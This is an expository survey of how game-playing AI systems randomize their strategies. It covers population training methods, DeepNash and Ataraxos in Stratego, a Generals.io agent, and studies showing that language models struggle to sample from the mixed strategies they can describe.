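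PSRO trains a separate network for each strategy, so every new one may have to relearn the basics of the game. Neural population learning, or NeuPL, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, puts the whole population in one network. An extra input specifies which member of the population the network should play as, for example by listing the opponent mixture that this member should respond to. The members share weights, so what one learns about the game can help the others. Simplex-NeuPL, from the same year, trains the network to respond to any mixture of the population, not just a fixed set of mixtures.

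A program can still play a population mixture with such a network by drawing the extra input at random before the game and keeping it fixed until the end. Someone who knows the network's weights but not the input still can't tell which member is playing.

In *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how much a short list of numbers describing a policy can reveal about it. They created many networks with random weights that played Kuhn and Leduc poker. Lists computed from a network's weights did not help predict its winnings against a random opponent. The better of two methods based on records of its play reduced the prediction error by 72 percent in Kuhn poker and 32 percent in Leduc, compared with always guessing the average.

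They also tested whether a program could recognize a policy from its play. Choosing among 500 policies, it was right 48 percent of the time in Kuhn poker and 58 percent in Leduc, compared with 0.2 percent for random guessing. An opponent who recognizes which member of a population mixture it faces can stop preparing for the others, but it still has to work out how to exploit that member. In Leduc, Wang and colleagues trained a program to respond to members of a NeuPL-style population from their descriptions. It won 0.26 per game on average, compared with 0.08 when the descriptions were random and 0.92 for exact best responses.

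### Choosing which strategy to add

In the second round of the double oracle example, adding paper to rock did not reduce exploitability, because the equilibrium within the population was to play paper every time, which loses every game to scissors. Playing rock one third of the time and paper two thirds would have been less exploitable. Paper and scissors each win only 1/3 per game on average against that mixture, and rock loses. This is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of rock and paper can achieve. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this minimum the population exploitability and uses it to decide which strategies to add.

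They first prove that using only results within the population can be very inefficient. For any rule that calculates the mixture from those results, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games, PSRO would need to add only a few strategies if the rule could use all the payoffs.

Global PSRO trains responses to several different mixtures in each round, using one network with an extra input. For each response, it estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding it. To make this estimate, it trains an opponent from outside the population while adjusting the mixture to resist that opponent. It then adds the response with the lowest estimate to the population, along with the opponent it trained for that estimate.

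The largest test was 13-card Goofspiel, in which players simultaneously bid cards for prizes. After 154 million steps of training, the estimated population exploitability was 0.046 for Global PSRO, 0.193 for PSRO with equilibrium mixtures, and 0.132 for the best version of NeuPL. Global PSRO had reached 0.160 after a quarter of the training. Performance dropped the most when Zhang and colleagues chose among the responses at random or trained only one response per round, so choosing responses well seems to account for much of the gain.

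The advantage was smaller or absent in simple games, and ordinary PSRO could do slightly better in Kuhn poker. The Goofspiel figures are estimates from trained opponents, which may have missed some weaknesses. Population exploitability assumes the player uses the best mixture, which takes extra training games to find. Zhang and colleagues did not count the games used to measure the final figures. They compared Global PSRO only with other population methods, so their results don't contradict the benchmark in which ordinary policy gradient methods did better than PSRO.

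### Drones that chase each other

Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, applied population training to a game in which one small drone tries to catch another of equal ability before time runs out. They trained 13 generations of pursuers and evaders against frozen opponents from earlier generations and some simple hand-written controllers. They did not build a payoff table or compute a mixture, as PSRO does. The best version drew opponents uniformly 70 percent of the time and favored difficult ones the other 30 percent. In the example with win rates of 90, 50 and 20 percent, a learner would meet the easiest opponent in 24 percent of games under this rule, compared with 1 percent under the rule used for AlphaStar's main agents.

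Each method's score was its success as pursuer or evader, whichever was lower, against opponents trained by the other methods. This version scored 0.59, uniform sampling 0.40, and training only against the latest opponent 0.27. With more varied starting positions, all three did worse, at 0.44, 0.19 and 0.15 respectively. Each figure is an average over only three training runs.

Favoring difficult opponents had an unexpected drawback. The training treated hovering targets and targets that flew in circles or figure eights as a single opponent. As the pursuer got better at catching the moving targets, it met the whole group less often, including the hovering target it still had trouble with. In extra training runs that counted the hovering target as a separate opponent, the pursuer learned to catch it.

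The policies also worked without further training in 42 flights on real drones weighing about 40 grams. The pursuer caught hovering and circling drones in all ten attempts. For the main comparison in simulation, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues turned off the policies' randomness, so each drone always responded to the same observations in the same way. The scores measure how well one fixed policy handles a variety of opponents, but an opponent trained specifically against that policy might still learn to beat it.

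## Stratego: a single network that randomizes its moves

Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces from the opponent. The strongest Stratego programs sample their placements and moves from a trained network's probabilities throughout the game. A program could instead use a population mixture, as AlphaStar's first version did in StarCraft.

### Forty hidden pieces

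Before play, each player secretly arranges their pieces on the four rows nearest them on a ten-by-ten board. Each side has a Flag, six Bombs and 33 pieces that can move, ranked from the Spy (1) to the Marshal (10). When a piece attacks another, both players see what the two pieces are, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. But a Spy that attacks the Marshal captures it, and only Miners (3) can remove Bombs. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game.

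A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in about 1.4 × 10^33 ways, while a Texas hold'em player has only 1,326 possible hands. Pluribus could compute its strategy for every hand it might be holding, but doing the same for every Stratego arrangement is infeasible.

A player who always used the same setup would gain little from hiding it, because opponents who had seen it before could go directly for the Flag. Smaller habits also help opponents. If the Flag always sat behind Bombs, an opponent could save Miners for the places where Bombs seemed likely and ignore every unprotected piece. Occasionally leaving the Flag unprotected makes it harder to find but easier to capture.

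Moves also reveal information. A piece that moves can't be a Bomb or the Flag, and a hidden piece that chases a known Colonel (8) looks like a General (9) or the Marshal. Opponents could rely on that inference if a player never chased with weaker pieces, but would soon ignore the chases if the player chased with everything. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, quotes a researcher who says that each bluff is worth less the more often a player bluffs.

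### DeepNash and its moving reference

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego entirely by self-play. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe its method, regularized Nash dynamics, or R-NaD. It uses a moving reference to stop self-play from cycling. Each round has three steps:

1. Change the rewards. A player who takes action a pays η ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) to the opponent, where π(a) is the player's own probability of taking it, ρ(a) is the reference's, and η sets the strength of the pull.
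2. Train on the changed game until the policies settle.
3. Make the settled policies the new references and start again.

The reward transfer discourages actions that a player uses more often than the reference policy ρ does. The opponent gains whatever the player loses, so the game stays zero-sum. Once learning converges, the policy satisfies π(a) ∝ ρ(a) e^(q(a)/η), where q(a) is the action's expected payoff in the original game.

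Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies, using η = 0.2 and references that show heads 99.9 percent of the time. Solving each round exactly gives these policies:

| Round | Player who wants a match shows heads | Other player shows heads | Exploitability of the worse policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90% | 26% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 47% | 39% | 0.23 |
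| 3 | 48% | 50% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0.01 |

Waiting for the policy to settle completely would take too long in Stratego, so DeepNash changed its reference after a fixed number of training steps, 10,000 at first and 100,000 later, and phased in each new reference gradually. The proof that R-NaD converges assumes that each round settles, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained network is close to equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues say that the network approaches an equilibrium, but they also say that computing a best response in Stratego is intractable, so they couldn't measure the remaining gap.

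DeepNash draws its setup one piece at a time, starting with the Flag and the Bombs. This behavior strategy can produce billions of different setups without storing a list of them. DeepNash almost always puts the Flag in the back row, often behind Bombs. It occasionally leaves the Flag without that protection, which Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who worked on the project, considers good play.

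DeepNash's games on Gravon, a website for online board games, include what a human observer would call bluffs. In one, DeepNash chased an opponent's Colonel with a Scout (2) as if the Scout were the Marshal. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy and lost the Spy. In another, the opponent mistook the movement of DeepNash's hidden Marshal for a bluff and lost a Colonel attacking it. Self-play can produce this behavior without a separate plan for deception. The network becomes more likely to chase with a weak piece when doing so wins games, and less likely once its opponent, which is the same network, learns to attack such pieces.

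### Small probabilities in a long game

A softmax gives every legal move some probability, including terrible ones. If a network has a one in a thousand chance of blundering on each move, it has almost a 10 percent chance of blundering within 100 moves. Opponents can exploit this by making harmless moves and waiting, even if they find no other weakness.

DeepNash therefore had a final stage of training that set probabilities below 3 percent to zero and rounded the others to multiples of 1/32. Ganzfried and colleagues had modified their poker strategies in a similar way, but only after solving the game. DeepNash kept learning during the rounding, so the network could adjust to it. Further filters removed obvious mistakes during actual games. The drawback of this rounding is that the program can no longer play a move with a very small probability, even when an occasional surprise would be useful.

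DeepNash won at least 97 percent of its games against each of eight older Stratego programs. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon and reached third place in both the yearly and all-time rankings.

Those games were a weak test of whether people could exploit DeepNash. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had already left Gravon, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy. They may be biased because they built a rival program, but DeepNash's later record supports their criticism. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

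### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues first posted their paper on the rival program, Ataraxos, in November 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with their estimate of $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

Ataraxos uses separate networks for setups and moves. The setup network goes through the 40 squares in a fixed order and gives a probability for each type of piece it could place there. Multiplying the probabilities of the 40 chosen pieces gives the exact chance of a particular setup. Someone who had the network could calculate that chance but still not know which setup was coming next. The move network gives a probability to every legal move. Both networks learn from the results of the same self-play games, which start from setups drawn from the setup network.

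The training is close to magnetic mirror descent, a regularized method that Sokota helped develop earlier. It pulls the move network toward a reference policy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random, so a Scout with many possible moves is no more likely to move than any other movable piece. The strength of this pull is 0.05/t^0.3 in training round t, which falls to roughly 0.002 over about 42,000 rounds. The move network's learning rate, which controls the size of its updates, stays constant for the first 2,300 rounds and then falls by a factor of 20.

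Sokota and colleagues reduce the size of the updates and the strength of the pull together, because large updates need a strong pull to remain stable. The program remained underdeveloped when they weakened the pull too slowly. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, but then its randomness collapsed, it stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit.

### One more update before each move

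Once training is over, Ataraxos still improves its move probabilities during a game. It uses a third network, the belief network, which learns from self-play to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what has happened so far. Before each move, the program does the following:

1. Draw possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network.
2. Try every legal move in these arrangements, letting the move network play both sides for the next 39 moves, with 1,000 of these simulations in total.
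3. Average the move network's estimates of the final positions to get a value q(a) for each legal move a.
4. Calculate new probabilities and draw the move from them.

The new probabilities are

π_new(a) ∝ [e^(q(a)) × ρ(a)^0.002 × π(a)^0.02]^(1/0.022),

where π is the move network's policy and ρ is the reference. This has the same form as an update in magnetic mirror descent, but it applies only to the current position and leaves the network unchanged.

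For example, suppose there are two legal moves, π and ρ both assign equal probability to them, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If the search values one move 0.01 higher than the other, the probability of the higher-valued move rises from 50 to 61 percent. A difference of 0.05 raises it to 91 percent. The search therefore responds strongly to small differences in value but keeps some randomness when moves are nearly equal.

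The search needed the pull toward the move network to improve play. With the full search, Ataraxos was 123 rating points stronger than the move network alone, enough to win about two thirds of games under the usual rating formula. Without the pull, it was 362 points weaker than the move network. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then relies too much on quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. It also loses most of its randomness, since a difference of 0.01 gives the better move a probability of more than 99 percent.

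The search makes the program's move probabilities harder to calculate. A different sample of hidden arrangements gives slightly different values and probabilities for the same position. Even with all three networks, an observer would have to repeat the search many times to find out how often Ataraxos makes a certain move. Setups don't have this problem because the program draws them from the setup network without any search.

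### Matches against champions

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, and the games were spread over three weeks so that he could prepare between them. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. According to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, de Boer considered the fixed strategy a large handicap for the program.

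The program drew a new setup for every game. It protected the Flag with Bombs about two thirds of the time, and players noticed that it put the Flag in a back corner more often than people do. They also found its pieces hard to identify from their movements. It used some bluffs less often than human players do, and it tried others that people consider too risky.

At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending and lost the other two. Sokota and colleagues also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, in which each player has only eight pieces and luck plays a larger part. It played four series of 50 games against two-time Barrage world champions:

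| Opponent | Version | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | Without search | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | Without search | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | Without search | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The 26–21 result could easily be luck, since a player facing an equal opponent would do at least that well in more than a quarter of such series. Niemeijer did worse in the other series, even though he had already seen 50 games' worth of setups from the same setup network. This suggests he hadn't found a serious weakness in the setups, although the search may have compensated for one.

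### What a match shows about exploitability

Moving first makes little difference in Stratego, so the value of the game is close to an even score. A program's exploitability is therefore how far above an even score an opponent could get by playing the best response to its strategy. That best response would do at least as well as any human, so a human who wins a long match shows that the program is exploitable. If the human loses, the program may still be exploitable.

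Niemeijer scored 15 percent against Ataraxos, counting draws as half a win. That is compatible with an exploitability of zero, but also with a large weakness that he didn't find. A score of 60 percent over hundreds of games would have indicated that Ataraxos was exploitable by about ten percentage points or more. His one win doesn't reveal a weakness, because even an equilibrium strategy loses some games. Perolat and colleagues make the same point about DeepNash's few losses to older programs, one of which occasionally won by taking big risks early.

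The series is still much better evidence than DeepNash's games on Gravon, because a top player had time and money to look for a weakness. If his chance of winning had been the same in every game, one win in 20 would make it unlikely that this chance was above about 22 percent. But he was trying to learn, so his chances may have changed, and a weakness he found in the eighteenth game would have had little effect on the score.

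A worst-case opponent would also know far more than Niemeijer did. He saw only the revealed parts of 20 setups, while a best response takes account of every setup the program might use and the probability of every move. Researchers could get closer to a best response by training a new program against a frozen copy of Ataraxos for millions of games, and Sokota and colleagues have published their code. If the new program won, its winning margin would show the least by which Ataraxos can be exploited. Failure would be stronger evidence than a human match that Ataraxos is hard to exploit, though still not proof.

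### Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand their territory and try to capture the enemy's general while protecting their own. They see only the area around their territory and move simultaneously, twice a second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for the two-player version with ordinary PPO. It played only against its current self, used no human games, and received a reward only for winning or losing.

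An entropy bonus, which fell from 0.05 to about 0.006 during training, kept the policy random. Straka and colleagues tried three combinations of schedules for this bonus and the learning rate, and all produced agents of similar strength. They suspect the size of the drop in learning rate matters more than the exact shape of the schedule, but they ran each combination only once.

The agent that played on the public server used averaged weights. After each round of training, Straka and colleagues multiplied the old average by 0.999 and added 0.001 times the current weights, so the average mostly reflected the last thousand or so rounds. This differs from the average strategy in fictitious play or poker because it averages the network's weights rather than its strategies, and draws mostly on nearby stages of training.

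The averaged version was weaker than the current one for the first few thousand rounds, because it still contained much of the network's poor early play. After that it was stronger at every test, by 65 rating points on average. Near the end of training its lead was 32 points, which corresponds to winning about 55 percent of games against the current version. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out abrupt changes and preserves responses to strategies that the current network no longer faces. Sokota and colleagues also used averaged weights for Ataraxos. The averaged version was about as strong as the latest one or stronger, and it varied less between training runs.

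During two months on the public server, the Generals.io agent won 82.5 percent of its 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the two strongest human players, Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, 189–67 and 32–18, including a few later games.

The agent's weights stayed fixed throughout, so Mithraaaa had 256 games in which to find a weakness, far more than Niemeijer had. But these were ordinary ranked games, not a series arranged to test the agent. After the two months, the agent won five of seven games against Mithraaaa and seven of eight against shimatetsu, so there is no sign that either player had learned to beat it.

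## Language models asked to randomize

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws a token at random according to them. Before the softmax, the program divides the logits by a setting called the temperature. A temperature below 1 makes the likeliest tokens even more likely, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token.

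A language model can play a mixed strategy by drawing its answer at random from its output probabilities, much as Stratego networks pick their moves, but only if it spreads the probability over several answers. To answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, for example, it needs a logit for A that is 0.85 higher than the one for B. Language models often put nearly all the probability on one answer, so repeated draws nearly always give the same result.

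Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how OpenAI's GPT-4o responds when asked to randomize. When the prompt asked for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, A's logit was 14.75 higher than B's, which gave B a chance of about one in 2.5 million. Without the stated probabilities, the gap was 6.5, so the instruction to randomize made the answer more certain.

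Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allows, B's chance would still be about one in 1,600. Getting B 30 percent of the time would require a temperature of about 17, which would flatten the distribution for every other token and turn the text into nonsense. In Foster's experiments with newer models, Qwen3.8 27B failed to give a valid answer in about 15 percent of replies at a temperature of only 1.5.

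Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds another source of randomness. But random differences in the reasoning change the decision only if they lead to different conclusions. If the reasoning always concludes that A is the better answer, the final token is almost certain before the program draws it.

### Favorite numbers

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 percent of the calls. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 percent of the calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model avoided it but gave 37 in 52 percent of the calls.

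The model does respond to the probabilities in the prompt. When A had a probability of 70 percent, it answered A in all 200 calls, and when the researchers swapped the two probabilities, it answered B in all 200. Another prompt asked for 1 or 5 with equal probability, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered 1 every time, which satisfied the ban on 2, 3 and 4 but not the equal split, since that requires varying the answer across calls.

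A language model can also describe distributions that it can't sample from. Jang and colleagues measure the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and intended probabilities. Always answering A when the target is 70 percent A gives an error of 0.30. Plain requests had an average error of 0.52 over five targets, and the best of seven modified prompts lowered it to 0.43. When the model wrote down the probabilities and ordinary software drew the samples, the error was 0.03.

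That comparison overstates the model's knowledge, because the prompt already contained the target and the model could mostly copy it. Jang and colleagues also used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, for which GPT-4o had to estimate the distribution of answers itself. Its average error was 0.22 when asked directly for the distribution, and 0.46 when asked to answer each question 100 times, as 100 different people.

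One of the modified prompts told GPT-4o to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and then answer A if the number was below 0.7. GPT-4o followed the procedure correctly, but the numbers it wrote for this task weren't random enough. They all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told eight language models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise. They varied p in small steps and made 100 separate calls at each value. In all eight models, the frequency of "1" stayed near zero while p was below one half, then jumped to nearly 100 percent above it. At exactly one half, the answer depended on a model's preferences between words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, strongly favored "sun" over "moon", but it never chose "sun" when the stated probability of that word was lowered to 49 percent.

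The word "cannot" in the title of Jang and colleagues' paper is too strong for one of the models they tested. Asked for a number from 1 to 100 in 200 calls, GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11 percent of the total. A uniform generator would give about 87 different numbers. When the target for its more common answer was 70 percent, GPT-5.4 gave that answer 77 percent of the time. It did badly on other targets, including one with two equal peaks, where its error was 0.5. Its results don't reflect a steady improvement across the industry, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91 percent.

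### What training does to the probabilities

Developers first train a language model to predict ordinary text, then train it further to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues compared models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, before and after instruction training. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama-3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-v0.3 and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5. The models weren't reliable before instruction training either, and all three failed on both targets with five unequal options.

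The developers of OLMo-2 released a copy of the model from each stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could see where the error grew:

| OLMo-2 after | Average error |
|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 0.236 |
| Training on example answers | 0.321 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on computer code, but not on instructions, had an error of only 0.168, so extra training does not always have this effect. In another experiment, the researchers added different fractions of the weight change from instruction training to the original model. The error grew with the fraction, even though the prompt stayed the same.

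Yang and Zhang suspect that the main cause is reinforcement learning on hard questions with one correct answer. This is probably at most part of the explanation, because 85 percent of the increase in OLMo-2 came before that stage. Mistral's error also more than doubled, although its developers describe its training as using only example answers, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Jang and colleagues point to a broader cause, which is that training rewards each answer separately. If one answer scores best, a model does best by always giving it. A program that learns poker by self-play has the opposite incentive, because its opponent learns to exploit anything it does too often.

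### Correcting the previous answer

A model that can see its earlier answers behaves differently. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in the same reply, with a 49 percent probability of "1", the first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". This brought the share of "1"s close to the target, but anyone who had seen the first answer could predict the second.

Longer lists had the same problem. If each of ten answers has a 15 percent chance of being "1", independent draws would produce three or more "1"s in about 18 percent of lists. The models usually produced exactly one "1", except for Qwen 3, which produced none in 98.8 percent of its lists. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's lists of 20 answers matched the target proportions almost perfectly, but the answers were in nearly the same order every time. When they asked for a list of just one answer, the original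 error returned.

Foster tested this with six newer models. Three have publicly downloadable weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). The other three are smaller commercial models from the leading companies (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), so the results don't cover those companies' largest models. Each prompt asked for one of two letters and stated the probability of each. The prompts covered nine probabilities from 1 to 99 percent.

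When each decision began a new conversation and the model reasoned before answering, all six behaved much like the older models. When the two probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen3.8 always chose the likelier letter, while Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. Nemotron often wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't generate random outcomes, and in about 80 percent of its replies it appeared to make up the result of an imaginary draw.

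Foster then had each model make ten decisions in a row with a list of its previous choices in the prompt. When the probabilities were equal, five of the models chose each letter about half the time, but only because they switched letters 80 to 99 percent of the time. Excessive switching also makes tennis serves slightly predictable, but the models' switching was more extreme. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas random draws would produce that split in about 12 of 48 sequences.

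The models differed when the target probability was one third, which strict alternation can't produce. Gemma and Qwen3.8 tended to choose the less likely letter a fixed number of times per sequence, and Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences. The commercial models mostly kept choosing the likelier letter. Across all the unequal probabilities, Haiku chose the less likely letter in 5 of 960 decisions, when it should have chosen it in about 166.

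### Losing every round with perfect frequencies

Alternation can lose badly against an opponent. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of matching pennies against each other. The prompt listed all previous rounds and stated that the equilibrium was a 50/50 mix. They tested Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion.

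At temperature zero, the three larger models settled into alternating between heads and tails in step with their opponent. Both players showed each face exactly half the time, which matches the equilibrium frequencies. But the player who wins when the coins match won all 50 rounds with Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and finished with a score of +42 with Qwen2.5-32B. The loser could have reversed the result by showing the same face twice and then alternating again, but never did.

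A program at zero temperature can't randomize, so this was an extreme test. But with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.7, pairs of different large models still matched the equilibrium frequencies while one player earned considerably more than the other. Matching pennies is also a famous game, and the prompt included its solution. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos created 12 unfamiliar games that have only a mixed equilibrium, labeled the actions Circle and Square, and left out the solution. None of the four models came close to equilibrium in any of these games.

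In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested whether models' choices depend on the previous round. They used a version of rock-paper-scissors where winning with rock counts double and the equilibrium strategy is to play paper half the time. The six models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In matches between models, a player's next move depended significantly on whether it had won, lost or tied the last round in 63 of 126 cases. The same was true of 36 of 90 people in an earlier experiment.

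The models also played bots that followed fixed rules. One bot repeated its move after winning, and after losing switched to the move that would have beaten its previous one. Models finished an average of 14.6 points ahead of it, while people finished 6.3 ahead. The other bot repeated its move after losing and switched after winning. People beat it by 24.7 points, but the models lost by 15.6, and DeepSeek-R1 lost by 52.7. Equilibrium play would have broken even, and this bot did not learn the models' habits.

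### Calculating the mix and then playing one action

In Yang and Zhang's tests, models often wrote out the right probabilities but did not choose according to them. One prompt described a fragment of genetic material that matched two genes equally well. Of the other fragments, 1,000 had matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B, so assigning the fragment to A with probability 0.4 would preserve the proportions. All five models in this test worked out the 0.4 probability but nearly always chose B.

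Yang and Zhang gave the same models a version of matching pennies in which the player who wants a match wins or loses $1.50 by showing heads and $1 by showing tails. That player should show heads 40 percent of the time. They report that the models could calculate the correct strategy but didn't carry it out. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched abruptly from one face to the other as the payoffs changed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 were inconsistent in more complicated ways.

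When Yang and Zhang put a similar problem into a business story, the models were less likely to look for an equilibrium. A startup earns $10 million if it makes a luxury product and its rival makes an affordable one, $15 million in the opposite case, and nothing if they match. If the rival only wants to minimize the startup's earnings, the startup should choose luxury with probability 0.6. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the rival would expect it to go for the $15 million and would match it by making an affordable product, so it chose luxury. A rival who anticipated that reasoning would also choose luxury and leave the startup with nothing.

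Foster's main experiment used Goeree and Holt's version of matching pennies, in which Row's prize for matching on Top is k and in equilibrium Row plays Top half the time whatever k is. At k = 8, the six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies after reasoning, about as often as Goeree and Holt's subjects did. At k = 2, where Row's two actions are equally attractive, the models chose whichever one the prompt listed first in nearly every reply. Foster listed each action first equally often, so the overall frequency was 50 percent even though no model was mixing.

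Column should play Left 25 percent of the time at k = 4 and 12.5 percent at k = 8. Gemini never played Left, and Qwen3.8 played it in about 2 percent of replies. Nemotron played Left 47 percent of the time in both games, because it again followed the order in the prompt. Haiku came closest, playing Left 19 percent of the time at k = 4 and 17 percent at k = 8.

Foster read 68 replies to find out how the models reached these choices. In all 16 of Gemma's replies and all 12 of Qwen3.8's, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. In the Column role, some replies picked Right because it had the larger probability in the equilibrium mix. Others reasoned that both actions earned the same, and chose Left because it gave the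 two players more in total.

As Column, Haiku could get near the equilibrium frequency without deliberately randomizing because random differences in its reasoning led it to one argument in some replies and the other in the rest. This resembles Harsanyi's purification, with written reasoning in place of the private leaning, so an overseer who could read that reasoning before the answer could usually predict the choice. But the match with equilibrium was probably a coincidence, since Haiku's frequency hardly changed when the equilibrium frequency fell by half.

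Gemini made inconsistent predictions in the two roles. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, but as Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize, and it always chose Right. It also sometimes recognized the experiment, since its reasoning mentioned Goeree or Holt in 42 percent of its Row replies at k = 4 with a base prize of $100. Its results may therefore partly reflect text about the game in its training data.

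Choosing an action without randomizing isn't necessarily a mistake in a single game, since nobody can exploit a habit they have never seen. But thousands of people can give the same problem to the same model. Foster compared separate replies to identical prompts in the Row role and found that they agreed at least 90 percent of the time, except for Gemini at k = 4. An opponent who had learned a model's habits in one negotiation could therefore exploit them against someone else using the same model.

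### Telling a model what to play

One possible fix is to state the equilibrium in the prompt. The model then doesn't have to find the right probabilities, but Foster's stated-probability task shows that it may still be unable to sample from them. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, avoided this problem by doing the sampling for the models.

In Yang's game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players secretly pick a horse they haven't used yet. The player with the faster horse scores a point, and each player scores half a point in a tie. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Against an opponent who does this, each of the player's horses is equally likely to meet any of the opponent's seven, so no order of using them does better than another.

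Before each round, the program privately suggested a random horse to each model, which could use it or choose another. Some prompts included a story that encouraged clever tactics, some gave only the rules, and some stated that random choice was the equilibrium. Two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the suggestions with every type of prompt, and Doubao kept using its fastest horses early. Three stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the suggestions much more often when told that random choice was the equilibrium, especially when playing each other.

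Against the weaker models, the stronger ones mostly chose their own moves instead of randomizing, and they usually won. Choosing moves this way can be good play against an opponent with obvious habits. Each pair played only ten tournaments, so the experiment shows more about which models would randomize than about how well they would do against a capable opponent.

### Giving a model a random number generator

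Foster gave the six models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 and let them decide whether and how to use it. In the stated-probability task, they used it in nearly every decision. Their average error fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what perfect draws would produce with the same number of decisions.

Almost every decision followed a simple rule, such as choosing the named letter if the number was below its stated probability. Someone who knew the rule couldn't predict the choice without the number, but could check every decision afterward from a record of the numbers. Foster never showed the models the seeds used to generate the numbers. A seed is the starting value that determines everything a pseudorandom generator produces, so an opponent who obtained the seeds would know every number in advance.

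The tool was less effective in matching pennies, where the models also had to choose the probabilities. The following table gives the models' choices after reasoning at k = 8, without and with the tool. The last column gives the average amount an opponent could gain by responding to the model's habits, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, over both roles and all versions of the game:

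| Model | Top as Row | Left as Column | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% → 55.0% | 16.7% → 10.6% | 25.8% → −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% → 58.3% | 23.1% → 15.6% | 23.6% → 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% → 73.7% | 1.6% → 8.5% | 21.5% → 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% → 78.1% | 0.0% → 0.3% | 15.9% → 6.6% |
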